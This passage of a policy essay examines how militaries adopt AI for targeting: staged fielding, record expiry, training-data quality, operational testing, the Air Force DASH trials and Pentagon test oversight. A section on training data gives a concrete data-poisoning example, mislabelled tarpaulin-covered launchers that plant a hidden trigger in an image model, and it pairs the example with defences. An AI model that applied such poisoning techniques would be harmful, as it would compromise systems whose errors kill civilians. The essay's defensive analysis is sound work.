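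Their case is strong where nobody can undo a mistake. It rests on concern for troops as well as civilians, since IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that wider use without adequate safeguards endangers US and allied forces. War on the Rocks adds a practical objection to the 30-day target. A rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has worked out where it fails.

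Events since January give that objection some support, because waiving requirements didn't remove the need for people and tools to do the work they called for. In March, two months after setting the 30-day target, the Pentagon was still looking for tools to test new models against military tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. War on the Rocks reports that the department then missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. In late October, a senior official asked an advisory board to study the remaining barriers to commercial AI on classified networks, including how to manage the models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

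But preparing first carries a serious risk that the preparation will never end. If a full assessment takes four months and a supplier replaces its model every three, each model will be out of date before the force can certify it. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and a cautious office can always ask for more. Some faults also appear only when soldiers use the system. The 18th Airborne Corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, didn't go especially well, and the corps improved the system by continuing to use it in exercises.

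### Staged adoption

CSET recommends that commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and context. They should be able to reverse the deployment, and should adjust or end it when conditions change in ways that affect the AI. Operators should start training in safe settings. This advice leads naturally to starting with a narrow scope and widening it as evidence comes in, though CSET doesn't prescribe fixed stages.

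The corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises are the best public example. They began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War. Each one starts with basic simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco describes 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, with a separate contractor running continuous tests. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases, operators disabled algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

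For target nominations, the software might first run in the background while analysts build their own list, with nobody acting on its output. Next, it could flag possible civilian sites in existing files. If that went well, it might nominate launchers and aircraft in one region, and only later buildings. Before each step, the force would write down what evidence it needs to continue and what result would make it return to an earlier step. This process doesn't have to take years. The original Project Maven went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, although its task then was much simpler.

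Staged adoption can still fail in two ways. First, an exercise tests people only on the problems its organisers thought of. A firing range, for example, won't include a school with an outdated database entry unless someone adds one. Second, moving to the next stage is easier than going back, especially in wartime. The number of Maven's US users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, with no published error rate to justify the growth.

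### Which preparations can wait

Much of the disagreement disappears when people consider one preparation for one use at a time. A preparation can wait until after fielding if someone will notice the resulting mistakes and can correct them before they do serious harm. By that test, nearly all preparation for the maintenance forecast can wait, and Hegseth's approach is right for it. When comparing plans, staff can add data sources as they go, but they need to know from the start which outputs they can't check.

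A force can adopt AI for target nominations with fewer preparations finished than Browne and Bailey's gates might suggest. Better displays and links to allied systems can come later. The force can also put off cleaning up the whole target database, because staff need a current check only on the entries they are about to use. If it has 10,000 entries and plans to strike 300 sites in the first week, it can start with those 300.

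Logging has to start on the first day, since nobody can reconstruct a decision without records. Before it replaces its existing process, the force should also measure how often that process lists a wrong target. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether the software made targeting more or less accurate, a question that the published figures on Maven largely leave open. Reviewers need practice, and the system needs a test in the region of use, before the first real nomination, because what the staff learn from an early mistake does not help the people killed by it.

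The power to halt a system and a working fallback also have to come first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may cut the people and time in a decision too far, leaving the force less able to cope when the AI fails. If a headquarters has reassigned the analysts whom Maven replaced, an officer who halts Maven also halts most of the targeting, and will hesitate to do it. A component can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance, as the order to remove Claude in 2026 shows. Staff cuts should therefore come last, after the force has practised working without the software.

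The same distinction helps in judging what the Barrier Removal Board should waive. The January strategy groups contracting, hiring, security approvals and testing as barriers to progress. Slow contracting protects hardly anyone, so the board can speed it up with little risk. But testing a targeting system with its real users may be the last chance to find a fault before it kills somebody. Some checks can get faster without a waiver. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army launched Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to speed up security accreditation for vendors' software, and that it plans to use frontier AI models in the testing. It is too early to tell whether the faster checks will catch as much.

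War may well begin before a force has finished preparing. The force can still use the software for launchers and aircraft in the open, where a recent image supplies most of the evidence, if it has tested the image model in that terrain. It can exclude buildings from the software's use until someone has checked each one.

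## Preparing the data

A rule that keeps unchecked buildings out of the software works only if staff can tell which buildings have been checked, and when. Most data governance consists of making that possible. The steps, roughly in order, are to list the datasets behind a decision, give each one an owner, record where every entry came from and when it was last verified, set an expiry date, link the databases that hold relevant remarks, give analysts a way to correct an entry, and stop expired entries from looking current. None of these steps requires AI, and most would have improved targeting decades ago.

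### Datasets, owners and dates

Staff build the list by working backwards from the decision. If the decision is whether to propose a building as a target, they can write down which dataset supplies each item on the screen. The image comes from one dataset, the building's function from another, and the no-strike zones from a third. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with one display. The single display saves commanders a lot of time, but people who had to open the target database separately at least knew that it was separate from the imagery.

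The list should also include datasets that are relevant to the decision but do not appear on the screen, such as the remarks analysts log in a tool. Central Command has 179 data sources, which is too many to prepare at once, but a proposal to strike one fixed building probably depends on far fewer.

Each dataset then needs an owner. The Department of the Air Force's *Data Strategy* (2026) divides the service's data into domains, each under a general or senior civilian called a Domain Principal, who must secure the money and staff to maintain the data. Seniority helps when an owner needs 20 analysts for a month, but a general can't know whether one building among 10,000 is still a barracks. Every entry therefore also needs an office responsible for its content. Naming a post is safer than naming a person, because officers change jobs every few years and many entries would soon list someone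 who had left.

The owner's staff record the provenance of each entry, meaning its origin and its later transfers and changes. The Air Force strategy uses "provenance" only for the origin, calls the later history "lineage", and adds "pedigree", a judgement of how good the origin and later handling were. The later history matters most when two databases agree. If one copied its entry from the other, there is only one source, and the agreement does not confirm the entry.

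Staff need to know when somebody last confirmed a building's function and how old the evidence was at the time. Software can easily record when somebody last edited an entry, but that date may mean very little, because correcting a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old entry gives it today's date. In the Minab case, the image on file was apparently several years newer than the written classification, so a single date for the whole file would have been misleading.

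### How long an entry stays valid

An expiry date should depend on how fast the thing changes and how much error the force will accept. Call the chance of a change in one year *r*, and the highest acceptable chance that the entry is wrong when it expires *p*. The entry can then stay valid for ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *r*) years. When both numbers are small, this is roughly *p* divided by *r*. With invented rates and a *p* of 2 percent, the results look like this:

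| What the entry records | Chance of change | Valid for about |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a mobile launcher | 50% a day | 40 minutes |
| Which unit occupies a barracks | 20% a year | 1 month |
| Function of a building | 1% a year | 2 years |
| Position of a building | 0.1% a year | 20 years |

A launcher's position expires too quickly to keep in a database, so the force needs to track it live. The force should accept less error where a mistake would kill civilians. If it accepts only a 0.5 percent chance that a building's recorded function is wrong, the entry expires after six months instead of two years.

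A force can estimate the rates from its own checks. If analysts recheck 500 sites after two years and find that 10 have a new function, the rate is about 1 percent a year. They should estimate it separately for different kinds of site, since an old base on the edge of a growing town is more likely to change than a missile silo in the desert. Some events, such as a new wall through the middle of a compound, should also end an entry's validity early.

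### Seven years without a check

Suppose a force has 1,000 site records, all correct when last checked seven years ago, and each site has a 1 percent chance per year of changing its function. The chance that a site has kept its function for all seven years is 0.99^7, or about 93.2 percent, so about 68 of the records are now wrong.

Now suppose staff check every site once a year, spread evenly at about 83 sites a month. On any given day, the average time since a site's last check is six months. The average chance of an unnoticed change is about 0.5 percent, so about 5 records are wrong instead of 68. At ten minutes a check, the work takes about 14 hours a month, or roughly two days for one analyst.

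The 1 percent rate is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. At 2 percent, the two figures are about 132 and 10. The comparison depends more on the assumption that sites change independently and steadily. If a country closed 50 bases in one year and turned them into housing, many records would become wrong at once, and a yearly check would find some of them many months late.

Many of these errors would also be harmless to civilians, because a barracks that has become an ammunition depot is still a military objective. If three in ten changes were to civilian use, the neglected database would list about 20 civilian sites as military, and the maintained one would list one or two. If a force picked 300 of the 1,000 sites at random for its first week, its list would include about six civilian sites with the neglected database and probably none with the maintained one.

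### Getting a correction into the record

Regular checks find changes on a schedule, but an analyst looking at a site for another reason may notice one earlier. The analyst who logged changes at Minab in 2019 used a tool with no connection to the authoritative database. According to The Decoder, at least two US intelligence databases have never had such a connection.

Linking a remark to the right entry is hard because two systems may use different names and slightly different coordinates for the same building. The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Software that matched remarks to the nearest entry within 100 yards could easily have attached a remark about the school to the base. A person therefore has to confirm doubtful matches. The link should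 also leave the entry itself unchanged, since the remark may be wrong.

Any analyst should be able to challenge an entry, including one who works for a different command. The owner could have 14 days to accept or reject the challenge, with a written reason. Most importantly, an entry should expire on day 15 if the owner hasn't answered, so that the owner has to respond or lose the target. Otherwise, overworked staff could ignore every challenge without consequence. Entries on a current strike list need a much shorter deadline, perhaps a day, and no one should strike the site in the meantime unless a named officer accepts the risk.

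The ability to challenge a target entry gives some power to people who are mistaken, and possibly to an infiltrator who wants to protect real military sites. A challenge should therefore suspend an entry rather than delete it, and the system should record who made it. Reviewers will then soon notice an analyst who has had 48 of 50 challenges rejected. Most mistaken challenges briefly delay action on one target, which is usually less harmful than a strike on the wrong building.

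The last step is to decide how the display handles expired entries. For general planning, it may be enough to mark them, for example by turning each symbol grey and showing the date it was last verified. For target nomination, the system needs to block the use of expired entries unless a named officer overrides the block.

Marks are useful only if regular maintenance keeps them fairly rare, and the same is true to some extent of hard stops. If nobody has maintained the database, nearly every entry is expired and nearly every symbol is grey, so the colour doesn't help anyone choose what to check. Something like this may have happened before the Iran campaign, when analysts had thousands of entries to update and the warnings didn't single out the school.

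### The objection that perfect data never comes

A commander may reasonably object that these rules would leave her with no targets when the war starts, because probably no armed force has ever had a clean target database. According to The Decoder, some of the target data US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Strict standards can also cause long delays. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, on the campaign against the Islamic State in 2015. Planners told him that approving a target could take more than 45 days because the rules for some targets required certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

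An expiry rule only requires staff to know how old an entry is, which is much easier than making sure the entry is correct. A force can add the rule to a very bad database by creating a field for the date of last verification and treating every blank as expired. Staff then check only the entries they are about to use, which takes ten analysts less than a day for 300 sites.

The checks don't have to be perfect either. If each yearly check misses one in five of the sites that have changed, some errors remain for a second year and a few for longer, so the database of 1,000 records settles at 7 or 8 wrong entries instead of 5. That is still far fewer than the 68 it had after seven years without checks.

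Some genuine military sites will still stay off the commander's list until an analyst reviews them, and the enemy may use them in the meantime. Ten minutes of review also won't settle hard cases such as the Belgrade embassy, which had no visible markings. If an expired entry describes an air-defence radar in open country that threatens aircraft tonight, an officer may be right to override the rule. The case for an override would be much weaker if the entry described a two-storey building in a town. The objection therefore justifies varying the acceptable error by target and allowing overrides, but it doesn't justify doing without expiry dates.

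### What the Pentagon's data rules require

The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a memo from the deputy secretary, requires all of the department's data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure (VAULTIS). Under the Air Force strategy's definitions, data is visible if authorised users can find it in a catalogue, and accessible if they can obtain it. Clear documentation makes it understandable, and a common format makes it interoperable, meaning that different systems can exchange it. Data is trustworthy if people can establish its quality from its recorded history.

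The 2021 memo turned these principles into five "DoD Data Decrees". Pentagon organisations must share data as widely as possible and secure the rights to use it, publish it in a common catalogue, and provide automated interfaces that other software can read. They must also store data in a form that doesn't tie it to one product, and protect it with good security practices. None of the five requires anyone to check that an entry is correct or recent. The memo also calls for data officers to manage data throughout its life cycle, which could include such checks, but it sets no standard for them.

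Staff could find the Minab entry, open it and combine it with other data in Maven. Judging by the public accounts, it probably met most of the seven principles. It failed on "trustworthy". It arguably failed on "linked" as well, because the analyst's remark was in another system.

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth orders everyone in the Pentagon to comply with the decrees. The Department of War gave the services and other components 30 days to send the Chief Digital and AI Office their current data catalogues for all classification levels. Intelligence data was to go through a parallel process on the same schedule. The office may also order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses one of its requests has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can take the dispute to the deputy secretary.

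The strategy has a procedure for dealing with people who withhold data, with a deadline, a written reason and a senior official to settle the dispute. Corrections need almost exactly the same procedure, but the strategy has no equivalent for people who leave an entry wrong.

Access is a real problem, and the order may well help. According to the Air Force's own strategy, poor tagging and cataloguing have left most of the service's data impossible to find or use. At an intelligence conference in Florida, Jananne Swoopes, a deputy director for intelligence on the Joint Staff, said of military data: "We need it integrated. We need it automated. We need it faster." GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* reports similar concerns from other officials there. Better access might even have saved the school, since an officer who found the analysts'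 tool in a catalogue could have searched it for Minab.

Wider access to a wrong entry just means that more people use it. A catalogue may list a database, its format and how to request access without showing that a third of its entries are ten years old. Two more columns would fix this with fairly little effort, one for the median time since verification and one for the share of entries past their expiry date.

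The Air Force strategy partly addresses this. It aims to increase the share of data assets with documented quality measures, and its definition of data quality includes accuracy and timeliness. It also lists the service's present failings, which include being unable to measure data readiness and making poor decisions because people favour readily available visual displays over the quality of the underlying data. People could make the same mistake with any map as convenient as Maven's.

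The strategy wouldn't have fixed the Minab entry, though. It covers the Air Force's own data and excludes intelligence production data, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence governs. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target database presumably falls under that exclusion.

### Control of data in NATO, Poland and Germany

In Europe, the public argument about Maven has mostly concerned who controls the data. NATO announced in June 2026 that the version at its military headquarters was fully ready in technical terms, according to UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters*. Germany has not introduced Maven into its own forces, and in April the head of its cyber command ruled out buying it, saying it was unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe,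 replied that customers decide whether the company's staff are involved and can run the software without them.

Poland, by contrast, signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). The five-year deal is worth about $300 million, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). Defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz promised that all the access keys, servers and information would stay with the Polish armed forces.

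Disputes over who controls a target database are reasonable, because a supplier that could read it or cut it off would have great power over its customer. But the Polish forces could hold every key to a server and still use an entry that nobody has checked since 2016. Control does make it easier to keep entries up to date, because a country that runs its own database can appoint owners and set expiry dates without asking anybody else.

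NATO has a harder problem, because an entry may come from one member state and guide a strike by another. The supplying country may refuse to reveal its source, such as a spy or an intercepted call, but it can usually share when the entry was last verified and roughly how confident it is in the information. The receiving force should treat an entry without a verification date as expired, even if it comes from a close ally, and should have a named desk in the supplying country to which it can send corrections.

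### Training data

A system looks up target records, but its image models also depend on the examples they were trained on. Bad training examples are harder to fix than bad records, because a model keeps what it learned from a mislabelled picture until somebody retrains it. Afina and Grand-Clément (2024) note in *Bytes and Battles* that suitable military training data is hard to find or create. They distinguish data cleaning, which removes errors at the start, from data hygiene, which keeps the data accurate and relevant afterwards. Data hygiene is easy to neglect once a model is in use, but a clean dataset can go out of date if, for example, an enemy repaints its trucks.

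Many image models learn from pictures that people have labelled, for instance as "tank" or "bus". Suppose each labeller gets 5 percent of 10,000 pictures wrong, and two people label every picture independently. With only two possible labels, they disagree on about 950 pictures, which go to a third, more experienced person. They make the same mistake on about 25. In practice, they will share more mistakes than this, because a blurry picture that misleads one person is likely to mislead the other. Letting labellers answer "can't tell" helps, as does checking some labels against ground photographs or other evidence from outside the picture.

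The pictures must also cover the terrain and seasons in which the force will fight. If 95 percent of the vehicle pictures were taken in summer and 5 percent in snow, a model trained on them might identify 90 percent of vehicles correctly in summer but only 40 percent in snow. Tested on the same mix, it would score 87.5 percent overall, yet it would misidentify most vehicles in a winter campaign. The force should therefore count its examples by terrain, season, time of day, sensor and camouflage before training starts, and where the count is low, either collect more or rule out using the system in those conditions.

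According to Military Times, the Pentagon's own data shows that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but any single accuracy figure is hard to use without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. The article also quotes Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Training a model on pictures of vehicles on parade grounds wouldn't prepare it to recognize camouflaged targets.

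Developers can partly fill the gaps with simulated images, which are cheap and can show rare scenes such as a snow-covered launcher under a net. But the model may learn something peculiar to the simulation, such as the way it draws shadows, so the force still needs real images to test the model.

An enemy may also tamper with the data, which specialists call data poisoning. For example, an infiltrator at a labelling contractor could add 200 pictures of launchers under a particular striped tarpaulin, all labelled as civilian trucks. The model may learn to treat the stripes as a sign of a civilian vehicle, and the enemy could then hide real launchers under the same kind of tarpaulin. Ordinary tests won't reveal the flaw, because the test pictures contain no striped tarpaulins.

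A force can make tampering with the dataset harder by limiting who may change it and by storing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters it. A fingerprint can't show that a picture was false when it arrived, so the force also has to record where each picture came from. A separate team should label a smaller test set that the contractor never sees. The finished model needs similar protection. GovCIO reports that US Strategic Command is working on a registry of its AI models and who has access to them.

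These measures work for image models that a force trains itself or commissions. A force that buys a commercial language model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to judge the model by how it performs in tests.

### Using AI to find stale records

AI could help with much of this checking. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake people made at Minab, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers can. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and software could search such listings overnight, in Persian and English, for every site in a target database.

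The US military apparently already had software that could compare satellite images of a site for changes. But former officials and experts told Albergotti that the usual practice was to run it when a human reviewer noticed something odd and flagged the target. A reviewer who trusted an outdated entry would have had no reason to flag it. If the software ran on every entry by default, the comparison would not depend on a reviewer noticing a problem first.

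Image comparison also fails if the older picture already shows the new use, because it only finds differences between two pictures. At Minab, the image on file was probably recent enough to show the school, so software that compared it with an image from 2026 might have found hardly any change. To find the error, the software would have had to compare the image with the written classification and detect that a supposed military building had a playground.

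After the strike, Palantir added a function to look for such inconsistencies, which may or may not be its Collateral Concern Check Framework. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the framework requires operators to check a set of data sources for civilian buildings, such as schools, hospitals and housing, near a proposed target. Making the check compulsory is an improvement on relying on a reviewer to suspect a problem. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a focus of the company's recent pitch, so Palantir has a commercial reason to present such tools favourably.

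The tool's users choose its data sources. If they leave out local business listings, the tool will miss any school that appears only there. Including a public map lets an enemy protect a headquarters by adding a fake school to the map. Operators can also misread a correct result. For example, the tool might report a school within 100 yards of a building listed in the target database as a barracks. An operator could assume the school is a separate building and choose a smaller bomb, when the building listed as a barracks is the school.

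Some changes in how a building is used don't appear in any of the sources. Families who have fled their homes may shelter in a military warehouse that looks the same from above, and no map or listing will show that they are there. A clinic may move into part of a barracks. Less public information is available in poor and rural areas, and it may stop entirely when a government shuts down the internet during a war. Finding these cases requires people who know the area, or several days of surveillance to see who goes in and out.

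Suppose such a tool, applied to the 1,000 neglected records, flags 80 percent of the 68 wrong records and 5 percent of the correct ones. It would produce about 101 flags, 54 of them justified. Analysts could check these in about 17 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole database, and remove most of the errors. A force with only two days before a campaign should certainly use the tool.

About 14 wrong records remain among the 899 that the tool didn't flag. Running it again next month won't help much, because it will probably miss the same sites for the same reasons. If the software then marks all 899 as verified, those 14 will look more reliable and might go unchecked for another two years. An unflagged record should therefore keep its old verification date until a person checks the site.

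## Testing the system in the conditions of use

Even a force that keeps its records current may not know how often its software reads them correctly, or what its staff do when the software is wrong. Operational testing can show both if the data, equipment and people resemble those of the coming campaign. Testers should test the model alone first, then the whole system, and finally the system with its users. Each step costs more than the one before, so they should find the simple faults early.

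### From the model to its users

To test a model that detects missile launchers in drone images, for example, testers run it on images from the intended theatre, taken with the same sensors and in the same season as in the planned use, and compare its labels with what was actually there. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the US rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent set of test cases that the developers never see and that includes conditions missing from the training data.

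Testers should keep whole flights, and preferably whole districts, out of the training data, not just individual pictures. Two frames taken a second apart in the same drone video are nearly identical, so a model trained on one will do well on the other without having learned much. Testers also need to test the exact version that the force will field. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing a model to fit smaller hardware may change its performance.

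The next test connects the model to the rest of the system and its live data feeds. A correct detection is of little use if it arrives late. If a video takes 20 minutes to reach the screen, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour may be 10 kilometres away by then. A faulty conversion between two coordinate systems could shift every symbol on the map by 50 metres. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's parts may not reflect how well the system performs in operations.

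A test of the whole system might also have exposed the weakness behind the Minab strike, if testers had put an expired entry in the database and checked whether the user's screen showed the entry's age.

In the last test, real staff use the system in their normal numbers and at the pace the commander expects. A trial with five cases an hour gives little evidence of how the system will work in a headquarters that handles 50. Testers should compare staff without the software, the software alone, and the two together. In March 2026, the Pentagon was seeking a testing tool meant to make this comparison, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, is run by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology.

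All three groups are necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff alone catch 80 of 100 faulty target files, the software alone catches 90, and staff using the software catch 82. Without the software-only group, testers would see a small improvement and miss that people were overruling correct warnings. If staff using the software caught only 70, they had probably stopped looking for errors themselves. Testers can measure this with seeded cases, which contain errors the testers already know about.

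### What "95 percent accurate" leaves out

Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. A detector finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its developer can truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. But only 95 of its 590 alerts, or 16 percent, are for launchers. The other vehicles outnumber the launchers by 99 to 1, so a 5 percent error rate produces far more false alarms than correct alerts.

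The Department of Defense's manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures of a model. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, and recall is the share of launchers that the detector finds. Both are 95 percent in this example. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It is 16 percent here, and it matters most to someone about to act on an alert. Accuracy can be almost meaningless when the target is rare. In this example, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99 percent accurate.

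Precision depends on the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles. If half the vehicles in a laboratory test are launchers, the same detector scores 95 percent on all three measures. In the field, its precision also falls as the campaign succeeds and fewer launchers remain, even though the detector is as good as it was on the first day. Once only 20 launchers remain among 10,000 vehicles, the detector raises 518 alerts, of which 19, less than 4 percent, are correct.

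Human checks help a lot but don't solve the problem. Checking 590 alerts at two minutes each takes about 20 hours of analysts' time. If the analysts confirm 95 percent of the real launchers and mistakenly confirm 10 percent of the other vehicles, their list will contain about 90 launchers and 50 other vehicles.

The commander should therefore hear that about one alert in six is a launcher, that the detector misses about one launcher in 20, and that checking the alerts takes 20 analyst-hours. She should also know where and when the test took place and what it left out, such as snow or decoys. It also helps to tell her how uncertain the results are. If the detector found 95 of 100 launchers in the test, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent.

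### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how the staff will use the output. If the headquarters can spare only 10 analyst-hours, it can check 300 alerts, so the detector may flag at most about 2 percent of the other vehicles. The developers can probably meet that limit by raising the confidence threshold for alerts, but the detector will then miss more launchers. Suppose a stricter setting flags 1 percent of the other vehicles and finds 85 launchers. It raises 184 alerts, nearly half of them correct, and misses 15 launchers instead of 5. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much harm a missed launcher would do to the force's own troops and how well analysts catch false alarms before anyone fires.

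The force should set maximum acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives before the test, because afterwards it will be strongly tempted to accept whatever score the system got. The system must meet these limits separately in each terrain and season in which the force plans to use it.

Testers need many cases to show that a system meets a strict standard. To be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 case in 100, they need about 300 cases in a row without it. For 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000. A dozen successful demonstrations can't rule out even a fairly common fault.

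It is also useful to compare a system with the people who do the job now. In the 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 evaluations, Maven scored 60 percent and human analysts scored 84 percent, according to War on the Rocks. Those figures would rule out replacing the analysts, but not necessarily using Maven to search images that no analyst has time to open, provided that an analyst checks what it finds. The Pentagon has no independent benchmark to show whether the gap has closed since then.

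### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published results from several trials of AI planning advice. In 2025, it ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which compared planning software with military staff. Both had to produce courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

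In DASH-2, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced 10 in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The software teams had had only two weeks to build their tools.

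Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy in DASH-2 as on par with human performance. The two accounts are compatible if the staff also made many mistakes. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This is good news for the developers, but it means a detail no user could see greatly affected the quality of the advice.

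Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Even if 90 percent were valid, 30 of the 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check them all. A commander needs two or three good options, so it would be more useful to know how often the software's top-ranked plans are valid. The Department of War says researchers also measured the operators' performance and workload. Those measures matter more than the number of plans for judging whether the software helps.

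DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 with six industry teams, one Air Force team, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force article, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best results were 97 percent valid.

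Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand so that its software could read everything. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

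The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, which somewhat overstates the software's advantage. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being valid, luck alone would raise the best tool's score to about 93 percent on average. Luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score lower next time.

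DASH-3 largely skipped the test with live feeds. Getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations of the real data. They also added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, although weather had caused the kind of error Claude described after DASH-2. The results are fairly good evidence that software with well-prepared data can plan faster and more reliably than people who are new to a problem. They don't show how it compares with specialists on familiar problems, or whether a hurried officer would notice the few invalid plans.

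The Air Force tentatively scheduled another DASH event for July 2026, according to the contracting site FedOps. Planting known faults in some of the plans would make future trials much more informative.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system and conditions that the testers actually examined. The manual requires programmes to re-evaluate their performance measures when new sensors, data or feeds arrive, or when the threat changes. A force can usually repeat just part of the testing:

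| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version | Old test cases, then a short trial with users |
| Theatre or season | Model test on local images, then a user trial |
| Sensor or data feed | Model test on the new data, then the live-feed test |
| Alert setting or screen layout | User trial |
| Staff numbers or pace of work | User trial |

Drift is harder to handle because it can happen without anyone changing the system. The simplest warning sign is a change in the incoming data. If the detector used to flag 590 vehicles in every 10,000 and now flags 1,200, the enemy may have put out decoys, or a camera may have developed a fault. Someone has to look at the images to find the cause.

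Analysts' checks of the alerts show how many are false. The number of false alarms per 10,000 ordinary vehicles is a more reliable measure of drift than the share of alerts that are correct, because that share falls whenever launchers become rarer.

Missed launchers don't raise an alert, so the staff need another way to find them. In the example, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged vehicles are launchers, and a random check of 500 would probably find none. The staff would do better to take launchers found in other ways, such as through intercepted radio messages, and check whether the detector flagged them too. Out of 40 such launchers, it should have flagged about 38. The force could decide in advance to suspend the detector if the number falls below 34, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1 check in 100. This method is imperfect because launchers that use their radios may differ from those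 that stay silent and hidden.

CSET recommends that units share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Otherwise a unit may blame its own inexperience for a fault that other units have also noticed.

### US test rules and the office that oversees them

The Department of Defense's manual covers much of the process described above. It requires test organisations to detect data drift in time, automate tests as far as possible, and support ways of reverting to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, whose test procedures it describes as not yet mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, also leaves generative AI to future editions.

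Maven's image models fit these rules, but its language model does not, for technical reasons. The guidebook explains that exhaustive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. This is a particular problem for a language model, since users can ask the same question in countless ways. Suppliers also replace language models more often than any other part of the system.

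The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational tests. The armed services' own agencies run the tests, while DOT&E reviews the plans for programmes on its oversight list and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any functions the law didn't require. He said this would save $300 million a year.

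The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office had 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Before the order, the testing office had 126 posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about two programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four after the partial recovery. The load on each assessor is higher than these ratios suggest, because the posts include administrative staff.

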